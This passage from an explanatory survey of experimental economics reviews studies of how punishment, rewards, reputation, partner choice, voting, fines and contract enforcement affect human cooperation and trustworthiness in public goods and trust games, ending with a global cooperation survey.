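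The match is impressive because only the combined model reliably produced this pattern. But local norms about how to treat neighbours and strangers could also produce it, and two peoples are too few to represent humanity. The results weaken the claim that habits from repeated interactions explain one-shot cooperation by themselves. They do not show that costly punishment evolved in the same way, because the game had no punishment stage.

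### Punishing contributors

People do not always direct punishment at free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 participant pools, mostly one per city. Fixed groups of four played Fehr and Gächter's game for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, where each token spent on punishing took three from the target. The researchers called punishment antisocial when the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

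Students punished free riders to a roughly similar extent in every pool, but antisocial punishment varied greatly. In some pools, people punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. The table shows average contributions in the three pools with the least antisocial punishment and the three with the most.

| Participant pool | Antisocial punishment | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment |
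|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Least | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | Second least | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | Third least | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Riyadh | Third most | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | Second most | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | Most | 10.0 | 9.9 |

The opportunity to punish raised contributions less in pools with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.76 across all 16 pools). In five pools, it did not change contributions significantly. Low contributors have less reason to give more if giving more also attracts punishment. Free riders who had been fined did raise their contributions by less in pools with much antisocial punishment.

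Revenge is a likely cause of antisocial punishment. Players did not know who had punished them, but a free rider could guess that it was the high contributors. Across all pools combined, people who had received more punishment in one round gave out more antisocial punishment in the next, and this effect was clearly significant in seven individual pools. Some antisocial punishment may not be hostile. If two players both give 5 tokens and one fines the other, the punisher may want both to give more. In most pools, antisocial punishment became lighter as the target's contribution rose, which fits this explanation. Other punishers may resent a generous player for making them look bad. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, which studied 1,762 adults from 15 populations, also found that people in several populations were willing to punish excessive generosity.

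Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where the rule of law was weak and where more people said in surveys that tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging could be justified. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that informal punishment complements good courts and police rather than replacing them. The correlation supports this, but it cannot show that better courts would reduce antisocial punishment. It links how students at a few universities punished to national averages, and countries with weak courts differ from others in many ways.

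### Retaliation and the cost to punishers

In most of these experiments, players who wanted revenge had to wait for the next round and guess who had punished them. In 2008, Nikos Nikiforakis added a third stage to each round of the public goods game, in which players learned who had punished them and could punish back. They retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Contributors became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did with no punishment.

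Even occasional retaliation makes punishing much more expensive. If one target in four responds to a 1-token punishment by taking 3 tokens from the punisher, the expected cost of punishing rises from 1 token to 1.75. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) lists four effects of punishment on contributions in Nikiforakis's experiment: 1.63 and 0.51 standard deviations among partners, and 1.03 and 0.21 among strangers. The lower figure in each pair probably comes from the games with retaliation.

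In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) studied whether punishing benefits the punisher. They had 104 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a 75 per cent chance of another round each time. In some games, players had a third option besides cooperating and defecting: they could pay 1 unit to make their partner lose 4. This option raised cooperation from 21 to 52 per cent of decisions when cooperating gave the partner 2 units, and from 43 to 60 per cent when it gave 3. Average earnings did not change significantly in either case.

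The people who earned the most punished the least. In the version with the smaller benefit from cooperation, none of the top five earners ever punished. When a partner defected, high earners tended to defect in return, while low earners tended to punish, which sometimes set off a series of mutual punishments. The link between earnings and punishment was therefore not simply due to high earners having more cooperative partners.

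*When Punishment Pays* objects that this design makes punishment pointless, because two people can already enforce cooperation by withholding their own, which affects only their partner. Players also had to give up the chance to cooperate in any round when they punished. These are good reasons not to apply the result to public goods games. Even if it did apply, it would not refute strong reciprocity, which holds that people punish at a cost to themselves for the group's benefit and so implies that punishers earn less than those who leave punishing to others. The lack of a gain in average earnings is more damaging to the theory, since that gain is the benefit punishment is supposed to bring the group.

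*The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) examined whether punishment works better when one player in a pair is stronger and so has less to fear. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating after their partner cooperated. Adding punishment brought no further benefit and sometimes made the target more likely to defect again and to retaliate.

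### Trust and the effect of punishment

Trust between members of a society could make punishment either more or less useful. People who distrust each other may contribute only under threat, so punishment may raise their contributions more. Yamagishi found that the individuals who trusted others least were especially willing to pay for fines. But trust could also make punishment more useful, because people who trust each other may expect others to help punish free riders, and may feel guilty rather than angry when they are fined.

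Balliet and Van Lange compared these predictions using 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 countries. They measured trust by each country's answers to the standard survey question. Punishment raised contributions more in countries with higher trust, and this remained true when they controlled for national wealth, democracy and several features of the experiments. Trust alone explained 11 per cent of the variation in the effect of punishment. Punishment raised contributions by 1.12 standard deviations in Denmark, which had the highest trust, and by 0.33 in Turkey, which had the lowest.

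The 83 studies provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the only data for ten of the 18 countries came from Herrmann and colleagues. The analysis therefore partly re-examines the same students. Saudi Arabia ranked third in trust, yet punishment had no clear effect there. When people say that most others can be trusted, they may also mean, for example, relatives and neighbours in one country and strangers in another. And trust may not be the cause, since people whose neighbours punish free riders and leave contributors alone have good reason to trust them.

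## What else enforces cooperation?

Peer punishment uses up money, and players sometimes punish contributors or retaliate when punished. Groups can also keep members contributing by talking, rewarding contributors, refusing to deal with free riders, or paying for an authority that fines free riders. The table shows what each of these arrangements costs once everyone cooperates, and whether a contributor can save money by leaving enforcement to others, as a second-order free rider does under peer punishment.

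| Arrangement | Cost when everyone cooperates | Can a contributor save money by leaving enforcement to others? |
|---|---|---|
| Peer punishment | Almost none | Yes, but only a little when few people need punishing |
| Talk | Time | No, since talk costs no money |
| Rewards from peers | Rewards must continue | Yes |
| Reputation | Keeping records | No, since refusing to help a free rider saves money |
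| Choice of partners | Comparing candidates | Hardly |
| Expulsion by majority vote | Almost none | No, if the whole group shares the cost |
| Fund that fines only free riders | The full fund | Yes |
| Fund that also fines members who don't pay into it | The full fund | No, once enough members pay |

### Talk without binding force

A promise does not change the payoffs in a public goods game. A selfish player would promise to contribute, hoping someone believes it, and then keep the tokens, so selfish listeners should ignore the promise.

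*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates from experiments and found that communication raised cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups. Whether people communicated before or during a repeated game made no significant difference.

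Face-to-face discussion lets people see each other, argue about the best plan and make promises, any of which might explain its effect. Olivier Bochet, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman separated some of these elements in 2006. Some of their four-person groups talked face to face, others wrote to each other in an anonymous chat room, and others could only propose contributions as numbers. Face-to-face talk raised contributions a great deal, and the chat room raised them nearly as much. Sending numbers had no net effect on contributions or earnings. Communication can therefore increase cooperation even when people can't see or hear each other, though it does seem to require words. Balliet's lower average for written messages may come partly from studies that allowed less conversation than a chat room does.

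A player who can send only a number can propose a target but cannot explain why the group would gain or ask the others to agree. When everyone agrees in discussion to contribute 20 tokens, conditional cooperators have reason to expect more from the others. People may also dislike breaking a promise, as second movers in the trust game seem to. Talk is not enforcement in the strict sense, because it does not change the payoffs, and it gives a determined free rider no reason to contribute. That may be why talk and punishment work well together. In the online experiments by Alsobay and colleagues, chat was the strongest predictor of whether punishment helped.

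### Rewards

Rewards change the payoffs, but they are expensive to maintain. In the game with four players, 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4, a player who contributes everything instead of nothing gives up 12 tokens, so rewards have to make up about 12 tokens per contributor in every round. The other three members could each give the contributor 4. But if everyone contributes, each member then has to give away 12 tokens in rewards. A member who contributes but doesn't reward the others keeps those 12, so the temptation to withhold rewards is as large as the original temptation to withhold contributions. In *Human Pro-Social Motivation and the Maintenance of Social Order*, Gächter (2014) contrasts this with punishment, which can work through a credible threat alone.

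Whether rewards sustain cooperation depends on how much they are worth to the recipient. In 2007, Martin Sefton, Robert Shupp and James Walker tested rewards that simply moved money from one player to another. Contributions rose at first, but players gave fewer rewards as the game went on, and cooperation faded. In a 2009 experiment by David Rand and colleagues, each unit spent on a reward gave the recipient three. Fixed groups of four played 50 rounds, and rewards sustained contributions as effectively as punishment did, while players earned more. Some of that advantage came from the rewards themselves, because two players who each spend 4 units on the other both gain 8. Exchanging rewards is therefore a second way of cooperating, which the experimenter pays for. Real favours can also help the recipient more than they burden the giver, but groups without such favours should get results closer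 to those of the 2007 experiment.

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 estimates from experiments on social dilemmas. Rewards raised cooperation by 0.51 standard deviations and punishment by 0.70, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 33 of the estimates concerned rewards, so the true average for rewards could plausibly lie between 0.31 and 0.70. The analysis measured cooperation rather than earnings, so it cannot show which method leaves a group richer. Both methods worked better when people had to pay to use them. Balliet and colleagues suggest that paying shows a person cares about the group, not just their own interests.

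### Reputation

Free riders may also suffer later, when people who know what they did refuse to help them. Manfred Milinski, Dirk Semmann and Hans-Jürgen Krambeck tested this in 2002 by alternating rounds of a public goods game with rounds of a helping game. In the helping game, one player could give money to another, who received more than the gift cost but could not repay the giver directly. Potential givers could see how the other player had behaved earlier. Contributions to the public good stayed high as long as players expected more helping rounds, and fell quickly towards zero when they did not. Players earned more when the games alternated.

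A player who refuses to help a free rider keeps what they would have given, so even a selfish player is willing to refuse. This removes the second-order dilemma, but anyone who sees only the refusal may think the player is selfish. Some theorists have proposed that such a refusal should not harm the player's reputation. Observers would then need to know how the free rider had behaved, and whether the free rider had been refusing to help someone who had behaved even worse.

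In most reputation systems, people learn whether someone has been trustworthy. *Trust and trustworthiness reputations in an investment game* (Charness, Du and Yang, 2011) compared this with learning whether someone has trusted others. In the study, 160 students in Shanghai played 36 rounds of an all-or-nothing trust game with changing partners, 18 as the first mover and 18 as the second. Depending on the condition, first movers could look up how often their partner had repaid trust, how often their partner had trusted others, or neither.

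| Record available | First movers who trusted | Second movers who repaid trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 24% |
| How often the partner had repaid | 54% | 66% |
| How often the partner had trusted | 54% | 28% |

Both kinds of record more than doubled trust, and they were equally good for the group because only trusting adds to total earnings. But a record of trusting gave first movers little protection, since most second movers still kept the money. A first mover needed repayment at least seven times in nine to break even, so trusting usually lost money in that round. Trusting paid off later, because people who had trusted often were more likely to be trusted in turn. With this kind of record, people who trusted more also earned more overall.

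When students looked up a partner's record, they trusted in 95 per cent of cases if the partner had repaid more than 90 per cent of the time, but in only 13 per cent if the partner had repaid 40 per cent of the time or less. Cooperation fell as the known last round approached and a good reputation lost its value. In the last six rounds, second movers repaid only 41 per cent of the time, even though their repayment records were visible.

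### Choosing partners and expelling free riders

People can also use such information to decide whom to play with. In a 2005 experiment by Talbot Page, Louis Putterman and Bulent Unel, participants periodically saw each other's average contributions and could pay a small amount to rank possible partners. The computer then grouped people who had ranked each other highly. Contributions averaged 70 per cent of endowments, compared with 38 per cent without regrouping. Sorting alone would not have raised the average, so people also gave more, either to attract good partners or because they had found them. People who rank others get a better group themselves, so they have little reason to leave the ranking to others. But Gächter notes that sorting works only if cooperators can recognise each other and keep free riders out.

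Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman tested expulsion in an experiment with 128 people. Groups of 16 played 15 rounds and could expel a member by majority vote. Expelled members then had to play in a separate group with smaller endowments. Contributions rose to nearly 100 per cent of endowments, and earnings were significantly higher than without expulsion. Balliet and colleagues estimated the effect on cooperation at 0.96 standard deviations, though with so few groups it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.80. Expelling someone who contributes nothing doesn't reduce the fund, whereas a fine uses up tokens from both the person imposing it and the person fined. But expelled members are worse off and no longer have cooperative partners to learn from.

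### Moving between groups with and without sanctions

In most experiments on punishment, the experimenter decides whether players can punish. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) gives a full account of a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach in which the players decided. The 84 participants, in seven populations of 12, played 30 rounds of three steps each.

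1. Every player chose to join either a group with sanctions or a group without them.
2. Players received 20 tokens each and played a public goods game within their own group, in which the experimenter multiplied the fund by 1.6.
3. Everyone received another 20 tokens. Players in the group with sanctions saw what each member had contributed and could spend these tokens on punishment or rewards. A token spent on punishment took 3 from the target, and a token spent on a reward gave the target 1.

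Players then saw the contributions and earnings of everyone in both groups. A player earned 52 tokens if the whole group contributed fully and nobody used sanctions, and 40 if nobody contributed.

In the first round, only 37 per cent chose the group with sanctions. They contributed 12.7 tokens on average, against 7.3 in the other group, but punished so heavily that they earned less (38.1 tokens against 44.4). Free riders earned 49.7 tokens in the group without sanctions and 30.2 in the group with them. In the second round, free riding became more common in the group without sanctions, as expected if people copied the highest earners. But contributions there soon collapsed, leaving free riders with little to exploit. From round five, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free riders in the other group, and people began to join them.

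About 27 per cent of those who switched to the group with sanctions went from contributing nothing in the round before they moved to contributing everything in the next. By the last round, 93 per cent of players had chosen the group with sanctions, and they contributed an average of 19.4 tokens.

Newcomers could have contributed and left the punishing to others, which is called second-order free riding, but 63 per cent punished someone immediately after moving. Second-order free riders still earned more than those who punished, but the gap shrank as free riders became rare. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned 98.7 per cent as much as those who did not.

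Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. The results met all the preset criteria for a successful replication in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of players chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw, players who chose sanctions did not earn significantly more than the rest. The early reluctance to choose sanctions did not replicate, as more than half of the players in every laboratory chose them in the first round. Those players earned less at first, as in the original experiment.

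These results show that many people will choose sanctions and that sanctioning can survive competition. They are weaker evidence that sanctions made the players richer, because the people who moved first were more cooperative than those they left behind. All the laboratories were in Europe, so the results also may not hold where antisocial punishment is common.

In follow-up experiments, Gürerk separated the two kinds of sanction. A group that could only punish did as well as the original one, but in a group that could only reward, contributions started fairly high and fell to a low level. In the original experiment, players contributed more after being punished, while rewards, which mostly went to people who were already contributing, had no significant effect. When team leaders chose between the two methods, almost all began with rewards, but most eventually switched to punishment. In another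 experiment, showing newcomers how previous groups had fared reduced the early losses. These newcomers joined the group with punishment more readily, reached full cooperation sooner and punished less.

### Funds that pay for punishment

Group members can also pay into a fund for punishing free riders, as participants did in Yamagishi's 1986 study. Researchers call this pool punishment. Balliet and colleagues found that incentives from a central source raised cooperation about as much, on average, as incentives from peers. But members have to pay into the fund before they know whether anyone will free ride, so they pay even when there is nobody to punish.

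Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues argue in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (2011) that paying in advance into a fund for punishment can nevertheless make cooperation more stable. When everyone contributes to the public good, peer punishers have nobody to punish and look exactly like contributors who would never punish. These non-punishers can become more common by chance until too few punishers remain to deter free riders. With a fund, anyone who doesn't pay into it is visible even when everyone contributes to the public good, so the fund can fine them too.

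The model follows a population of 100 players who imitate those with higher earnings and occasionally try something new. In one version, players meet in groups of five, and each earns 2 units if all contribute and nobody has to punish. Paying into the punishment fund costs 0.7, which leaves 1.3, while a player who stays out of the project earns 1. A member who stops paying when the other four pay saves 0.7 but is fined 0.7 for each payer, or 2.8. This makes second-order free riding unprofitable, and players who pay into the fund come to dominate the population. If the fund fines only those who don't contribute to the public good, peer punishers dominate instead, although cooperation repeatedly breaks down and recovers.

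Both results hold only if players can opt out. If everyone has to take part, free riders take over and neither kind of punishment gets started. When players can opt out, they abandon a project full of free riders, which gives a few cooperators a chance to start again.

Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, tested the model with 20 groups of five. Players could take a safe €0.40 or join a public goods game and choose whether to contribute €0.50. Before seeing the contributions, they could also pay €0.50 for a "police" that took €1 from each free rider for every member who had paid. In the first ten rounds of the main game, only free riders faced fines. In the last 15, contributors who had not paid for punishment also faced them.

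In the eight groups that could use both peer punishment and the police, a majority paid for the police in 87.5 per cent of the last ten rounds. Peer punishment almost disappeared, but earnings fell significantly. If everyone contributed and nobody punished, each player earned €1.05 a round; if everyone also paid for the police, each earned €0.55. Traulsen and colleagues had set the cost high to see whether players would accept lower earnings for more stable cooperation, so a cheaper fund might be less wasteful.

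The title overstates the evidence that players preferred the police to peer punishment. A player who stopped paying for the police while the other four paid would have saved €0.50 and lost €4. Before the fines for non-payers began, players used the police only slightly more than peer punishment. That small difference is more surprising than the later one, because under the model, peer punishment should have been more common at that stage.

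Fining non-payers works only if the fund has enough money to do it. Suppose each of four members can pay 1 token into a fund, which takes as many tokens from non-payers as it has collected. If three members pay and the fourth doesn't, the fourth saves 1 token but loses 3. If nobody else pays, a member who pays loses 1 token without avoiding any fine. Members therefore face a coordination problem, in which paying is the best choice only if enough others pay.

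Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, examined whom such a fund should fine first. When each token in the fund removed one token from a target, contributions to the public good were highest if the fund fined members who hadn't paid into it first and free riders second. When it fined free riders first, it spent its money before reaching the non-payers, and members gave it little support. A fund that fined only non-payers collected plenty of money but did not produce high contributions to the public good. When each token removed three, the fund could afford both kinds of fine, and the order made no difference. Even the successful funds did not significantly raise group earnings, partly because members kept paying into the fund after everyone had begun to contribute to the public good.

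Two other proposals are meant to make punishment easier to fund. In an experiment reported in *The relationship of the source of punishment and personality traits* (Rodrigues, Leipold and colleagues, 2024), people contributed and punished the most when they could pay for punishment out of the common pool. This spreads the cost of punishing, but also lets people punish at others' expense. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) addresses how to start a punishment fund when few people pay into it. In its model, a second fund rewards contributors, including those who pay for punishment, and disappears once the punishment fund is established.

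### Rules adopted by vote

A group can also vote on its rules. Matthias Sutter, Stefan Haigner and Martin Kocher found in 2010 that people cooperated more under rules their group had chosen than when the experimenter imposed the same rules. Groups usually voted for rewards, although punishment sustained higher contributions. In a 2014 experiment by Thomas Markussen, Putterman and Jean-Robert Tyran, groups could choose between peer punishment and a central system of fines. They chose peer punishment surprisingly often, especially when the central system was expensive. Fines too small to deter a selfish player worked better when groups had voted for them, and so did peer punishment.

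Voting can also prevent antisocial punishment. Arhan Ertan, Page and Putterman let groups vote on whom their members could punish. No group allowed members to punish high contributors, and most eventually allowed them to punish low contributors, which led to high contributions and earnings. However, the participants were American, and groups in Athens or Muscat, where antisocial punishment is far more common, might vote differently.

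Groups that vote for a rule may be more cooperative anyway, so in a 2010 experiment Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Putterman had a computer sometimes override the vote. Among people who had voted the same way, the rule raised cooperation more when their group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it.

A vote to tax everyone also binds the minority, so nobody can support the rule and leave the cost to others. In the laboratory, though, the experimenter's computer collects the money and imposes the fines without fail. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to make members pay and stop the collector from keeping the money, and each member would again prefer that others do this. Sigmund and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves open who "guards the guardians".

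## Can penalties and control weaken trustworthiness?

In a trust game or an employment contract, one person relies on the other's honesty and may be able to threaten, monitor or restrict them. These measures should make selfish people behave better, or at least no worse. But many second movers in trust games return money when nothing forces them to, and a threat might make them less willing to do so. Economists call this loss of voluntary cooperation crowding out.

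### Rewards and penalties after the work

In *Fairness and Retaliation*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) describe a 1997 experiment they ran with Georg Kirchsteiger in which enforcement worked well. Six employers and eight workers played a version of the gift-exchange game in which employers also asked for an effort level between 1 and 10. Workers could still choose any level, and a selfish worker would choose 1.

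Employers asked for an average effort of 7 and got 4.4. Workers did less than the employer asked in 83 per cent of cases, though they usually did more than the minimum. In another version, employers could spend tokens after seeing the worker's effort, and each token raised or lowered the worker's earnings by 2.5 tokens. A selfish employer would spend nothing, but employers punished 68 per cent of workers who fell short and rewarded 70 per cent of those who did more than asked. They even rewarded 41 per cent of those who did exactly what they were asked.

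When workers could expect these responses, only 26 per cent did less than the employer had requested, and 38 per cent did more. Combined earnings rose by 40 per cent, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. Because employers could both reward and punish, the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from punishment. Employers also responded to what a worker had done rather than threatening the worker beforehand.

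### A fine attached to a demand

Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, tested a threat without rewards. Their 238 participants, students at the University of Bonn, each played a trust game once. Both players started with 10 units, and the first mover chose how much to send and stated how much they wanted back. In one condition, the first mover could also attach a fine of 4 units, which the second mover would lose by returning less than the requested amount. The second mover knew whether the first mover had attached the fine before returning anything. The first mover neither paid for the fine nor received it.

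A selfish second mover would return up to 4 units to avoid the fine and nothing if there were no fine, so a first mover who expected selfishness would always threaten the fine. In the first of two experiments, 30 of the 45 first movers who had the option did so. The table gives the average results.

| | No fine available | Fine attached | Fine available but not attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
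| Amount sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Amount returned | 7.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Share of the tripled amount returned | 41% | 30% | 48% |
| First mover's earnings | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Second mover's earnings | 21.8 | 22.4 | 23.5 |

First movers who used the fine ended with less than the 10 units they started with. A third of their partners returned nothing, but when first movers chose not to use the fine, every partner returned something.

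First movers who declined to use the fine had also sent more, which could explain part of the difference. Holding constant the amounts sent and requested, Fehr and Rockenbach estimate that the fine reduced returns by 4.56 units. The comparison is reasonable even though first movers chose whether to use the fine, because second movers knew nothing else about them. But the estimate combines the effects of resentment of the fine and gratitude towards partners who could have used it and didn't. When no fine was available, returns fell between those with the fine and those where the first mover declined it. This suggests that both reactions mattered, but the groups were too small to measure each one precisely.

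The fine reduced returns most when first movers asked for more than an equal split. Returning two thirds of the tripled amount leaves both players with the same earnings. When first movers asked for that much or less, second movers returned 35 per cent with the fine and 43 per cent when the first mover had declined to use it. This difference was not significant. When first movers asked for more, the figures were 22 and 60 per cent. The 60 per cent figure comes from very few people, since only 15 first movers declined to use the fine.

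Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that people resist a penalty that serves the punisher's greed but accept one they see as legitimate, such as the punishment of a free rider. The size of the penalty may matter too. First movers who attached the fine asked for roughly 14 units on average, so a selfish second mover earned more by keeping everything and paying the fine of 4. In the Zurich public goods experiment, by contrast, players in fixed groups typically lost more from being punished than they gained by withholding contributions.

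First movers might have used the fine because they did not expect it to backfire. Fehr and Rockenbach therefore showed another 50 first movers charts of how second movers had responded in the first experiment. Thirty-four of the 50 still attached the fine. Because the fine paid them nothing, it could not have served as insurance. Many of them probably attached it because they wanted cheats to suffer.

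### A fine as a price

A fine may also change what people think they owe. In 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that parents collected their children late from day-care centres about twice as often after the centres began to fine them for it. The centres withdrew the fine after 12 weeks, but parents continued to come late at the higher rate. One interpretation is that parents had felt obliged not to keep the teachers waiting, and that the fine turned lateness into something they could buy.

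Some second movers in Bonn may also have seen the 4-unit fine as the price of keeping the rest. Those who incurred it did not just subtract it from what they would otherwise have returned. They returned 2.9 units on average, and at least half of them returned nothing, while those who met the request returned an average of 9.5. But selfish people would have made the same choice, so we can't tell from the amounts alone how second movers understood the fine.

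### Setting a minimum

The person in control can rule out the most selfish choices instead of threatening a penalty. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) studied this with a principal, who depends on someone else's work, and an agent, who does the work. The agent had 120 points and chose how many to give up, and the principal received twice that number. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a minimum or leave the agent free to choose.

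Most agents gave less when the principal required a minimum. Minimums of 5 and 10 points lowered the average amount, but a minimum of 20 left it about the same. Most agents who had reacted badly to the requirement said, when asked, they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

A low minimum can reduce average giving even when a high one would raise it. Suppose that four of ten agents are selfish and give nothing, while the other six give 30 points each, for an average of 18. If a minimum of 5 makes the selfish agents give 5 but leads the other six to cut their gifts to 15, the average falls to 11. With a minimum of 20, the selfish agents have to give 20, so the average rises from 18 to 20 even if the other six cut their gifts to 20.

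Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with the two lower minimums. They largely confirmed that control makes some agents give less, but this loss was usually too small to outweigh what the principal gained from selfish agents. Control does seem to reduce goodwill, but it may leave the principal worse off less often than Falk and Kosfeld's original results suggest.

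Who imposes control should matter a great deal if agents are reacting to distrust, but not if they mainly resent losing their freedom. Burdin, Halliday and Landini separated these explanations in *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control* by comparing control by the principal with control by a third party. They emphasise the benefit of choosing not to control, which resembles the generous returns in Bonn when first movers chose not to use the fine.

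Two other experiments suggest that the source of control matters. De Chiara, Engl and colleagues (2025), in *Control aversion in hierarchies*, found that people reacted more negatively to control by a direct superior than by someone higher up. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports that control had hidden costs even when the principal and the agent had the same financial interests, but that impersonal rules reduced them. Consent may also help, since Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider found in 2012 that a minimum both sides had agreed on often did not reduce effort.

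### Weak, middling and strong courts

*More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001) examined how the chance that a court will enforce a contract affects honesty. In the game, a first mover can refuse a contract, which gives each player $0.50. If the first mover accepts and the second mover keeps the contract, each gets $1.50. If the second mover breaks it, a court may enforce it. The first mover then still gets $1.50, and the second mover, who pays the legal costs, gets $1.20. If the court doesn't enforce it, the second mover gets $2.50 and the first mover gets $0.20.

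Let *p* be the chance that the court enforces the contract. A selfish second mover breaks the contract if

1.20*p* + 2.50(1 − *p*) > 1.50,

which is true when *p* is below about 77 per cent. A first mover who expects this will still accept the contract if

1.50*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) > 0.50,

or when *p* is above about 23 per cent. The table shows what each player can expect from a broken contract at the three levels of enforcement in the experiment.

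| Chance of enforcement | First mover's average earnings | Second mover's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.33 | $2.37 |
| 50% | $0.85 | $1.85 |
| 90% | $1.37 | $1.33 |

With a 90 per cent chance of enforcement, even selfish second movers keep the contract, because breaking it earns them $1.33 on average and keeping it earns $1.50. With a 50 per cent chance, first movers accept contracts with anyone, since even a contract that will be broken is worth more on average than refusing. Dishonest second movers then earn more than honest ones. With a 10 per cent chance, first movers accept only if they trust the other person. Someone known to be dishonest gets no contract and earns $0.50, while an honest person earns $1.50.

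Bohnet and colleagues assume that people gradually adopt the attitudes that pay best. Their model therefore predicts that honesty will spread when enforcement is weak and die out when it is moderate. The prediction for weak enforcement holds only if first movers are fairly good at recognising honest partners. Otherwise, dishonest people get enough contracts to do better than honest people.

To test the model, the researchers had 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard play nine rounds. In the first three rounds, the chance of enforcement differed between sessions, and in some it was 10 per cent. In the last six, it was 10 per cent in every session. Players changed partners every round in five of the six sessions. The table, calculated from the published decisions in those five sessions, shows how often second movers kept contracts that first movers had accepted.

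| University | Chance of enforcement, rounds 1–3 | Contracts kept, rounds 1–3 | Contracts kept, rounds 4–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 10% | 13% | 82% |
| Berkeley | 50% | 21% | 32% |
| Berkeley | 90% | 86% | 52% |
| Harvard | 10% | 61% | 65% |
| Harvard | 50% | 43% | 88% |

In the Berkeley sessions, second movers who had started with middling enforcement were the least trustworthy later on, which fits the model. At Harvard, second movers with that start were more trustworthy than those who had weak enforcement throughout. A statistical analysis of all five sessions still linked longer experience of weak enforcement to greater honesty, after allowing for differences between individuals. But only two sessions started with middling enforcement, and their results were opposite, so they are weak evidence that it does lasting harm.

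There is better evidence that people became more honest under weak enforcement. Of the 69 second movers, 33 switched from breaking contracts to keeping them and did not switch back. The share of contracts kept reached 77 per cent in the last round, when honesty could no longer encourage future trust. The model's explanation cannot account for this, because first movers saw only the group's overall results and so could not single out honest partners and reward them with contracts. Perhaps second movers felt more obliged to someone who had taken a large risk on them.

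### When enforcement still pays

Enforcement is most likely to work when it is strong enough to make honesty the best choice for a selfish person. Second movers kept 86 per cent of contracts in the first three rounds when the chance of enforcement was 90 per cent. A weaker penalty may fail to deter selfish people and also reduce everyone else's goodwill.

A penalty can reduce effort and the two sides' combined earnings but still raise the employer's profit, so an employer may have good reason to use it. In another experiment described by Fehr and Gächter, employers could set a fine for workers who did less than they had agreed to. Employers had a one in three chance of proving that a worker had fallen short, and the largest permitted fine was just enough to make a selfish worker choose an effort of 4. At all but the lowest levels of pay, workers put in less effort on average than workers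 in a version without fines. Combined earnings also fell, but employers made more profit because most of them threatened the maximum fine and offered much lower wages.

Enforcement can also protect the person who does the work. In *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) created markets in which seven principals hired from among ten agents over 15 rounds. Agents could always choose any effort level, but the researchers varied whether principals had to pay promised wages and whether principals could recognise agents they had hired before. They also varied trust by showing principals examples of either trustworthy or untrustworthy agents from earlier sessions.

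When wage promises were not binding, principals rarely kept them, and agents made little effort whether or not principals had started with high trust. When promises were binding, trusting principals offered higher wages and got more effort. But some agents made only the minimum effort whatever their wage, so high wages were unprofitable on average, and principals gradually lowered them.

High trust had a large and lasting benefit only when principals could also recognise agents, although effort fell near the end of the game. Recognising agents let principals offer high wages to those who had worked hard before, and low wages or no job to the rest. Principals who had seen untrustworthy examples could also recognise agents, but they offered low wages from the start, so they never found out which agents would have repaid a higher wage with more effort.

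## What have psychology, neuroscience and anthropology learned from the games?

The first cooperation experiment to use representative samples from around the world found pessimism about strangers, like that of the principals who offered low wages, almost everywhere. The economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk added a two-player game to a Gallup survey, and *Homo cooperans* (2026) reports the choices of 101,123 people in 125 countries. About 69 per cent cooperated, but on average people expected only 47 per cent of others in their country to do so, according to the University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate* (2026).

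### A climate donation in 125 countries

Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, describe the game in an earlier analysis of half the sample. Two strangers from the same country each chose between $100 and $70, or sums with the same purchasing power in local currency. If both chose $70, the researchers would also give $400 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions.

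| Player's choice | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $70, and $400 for the charity | $70 |
| Defect | $100 | $100 |

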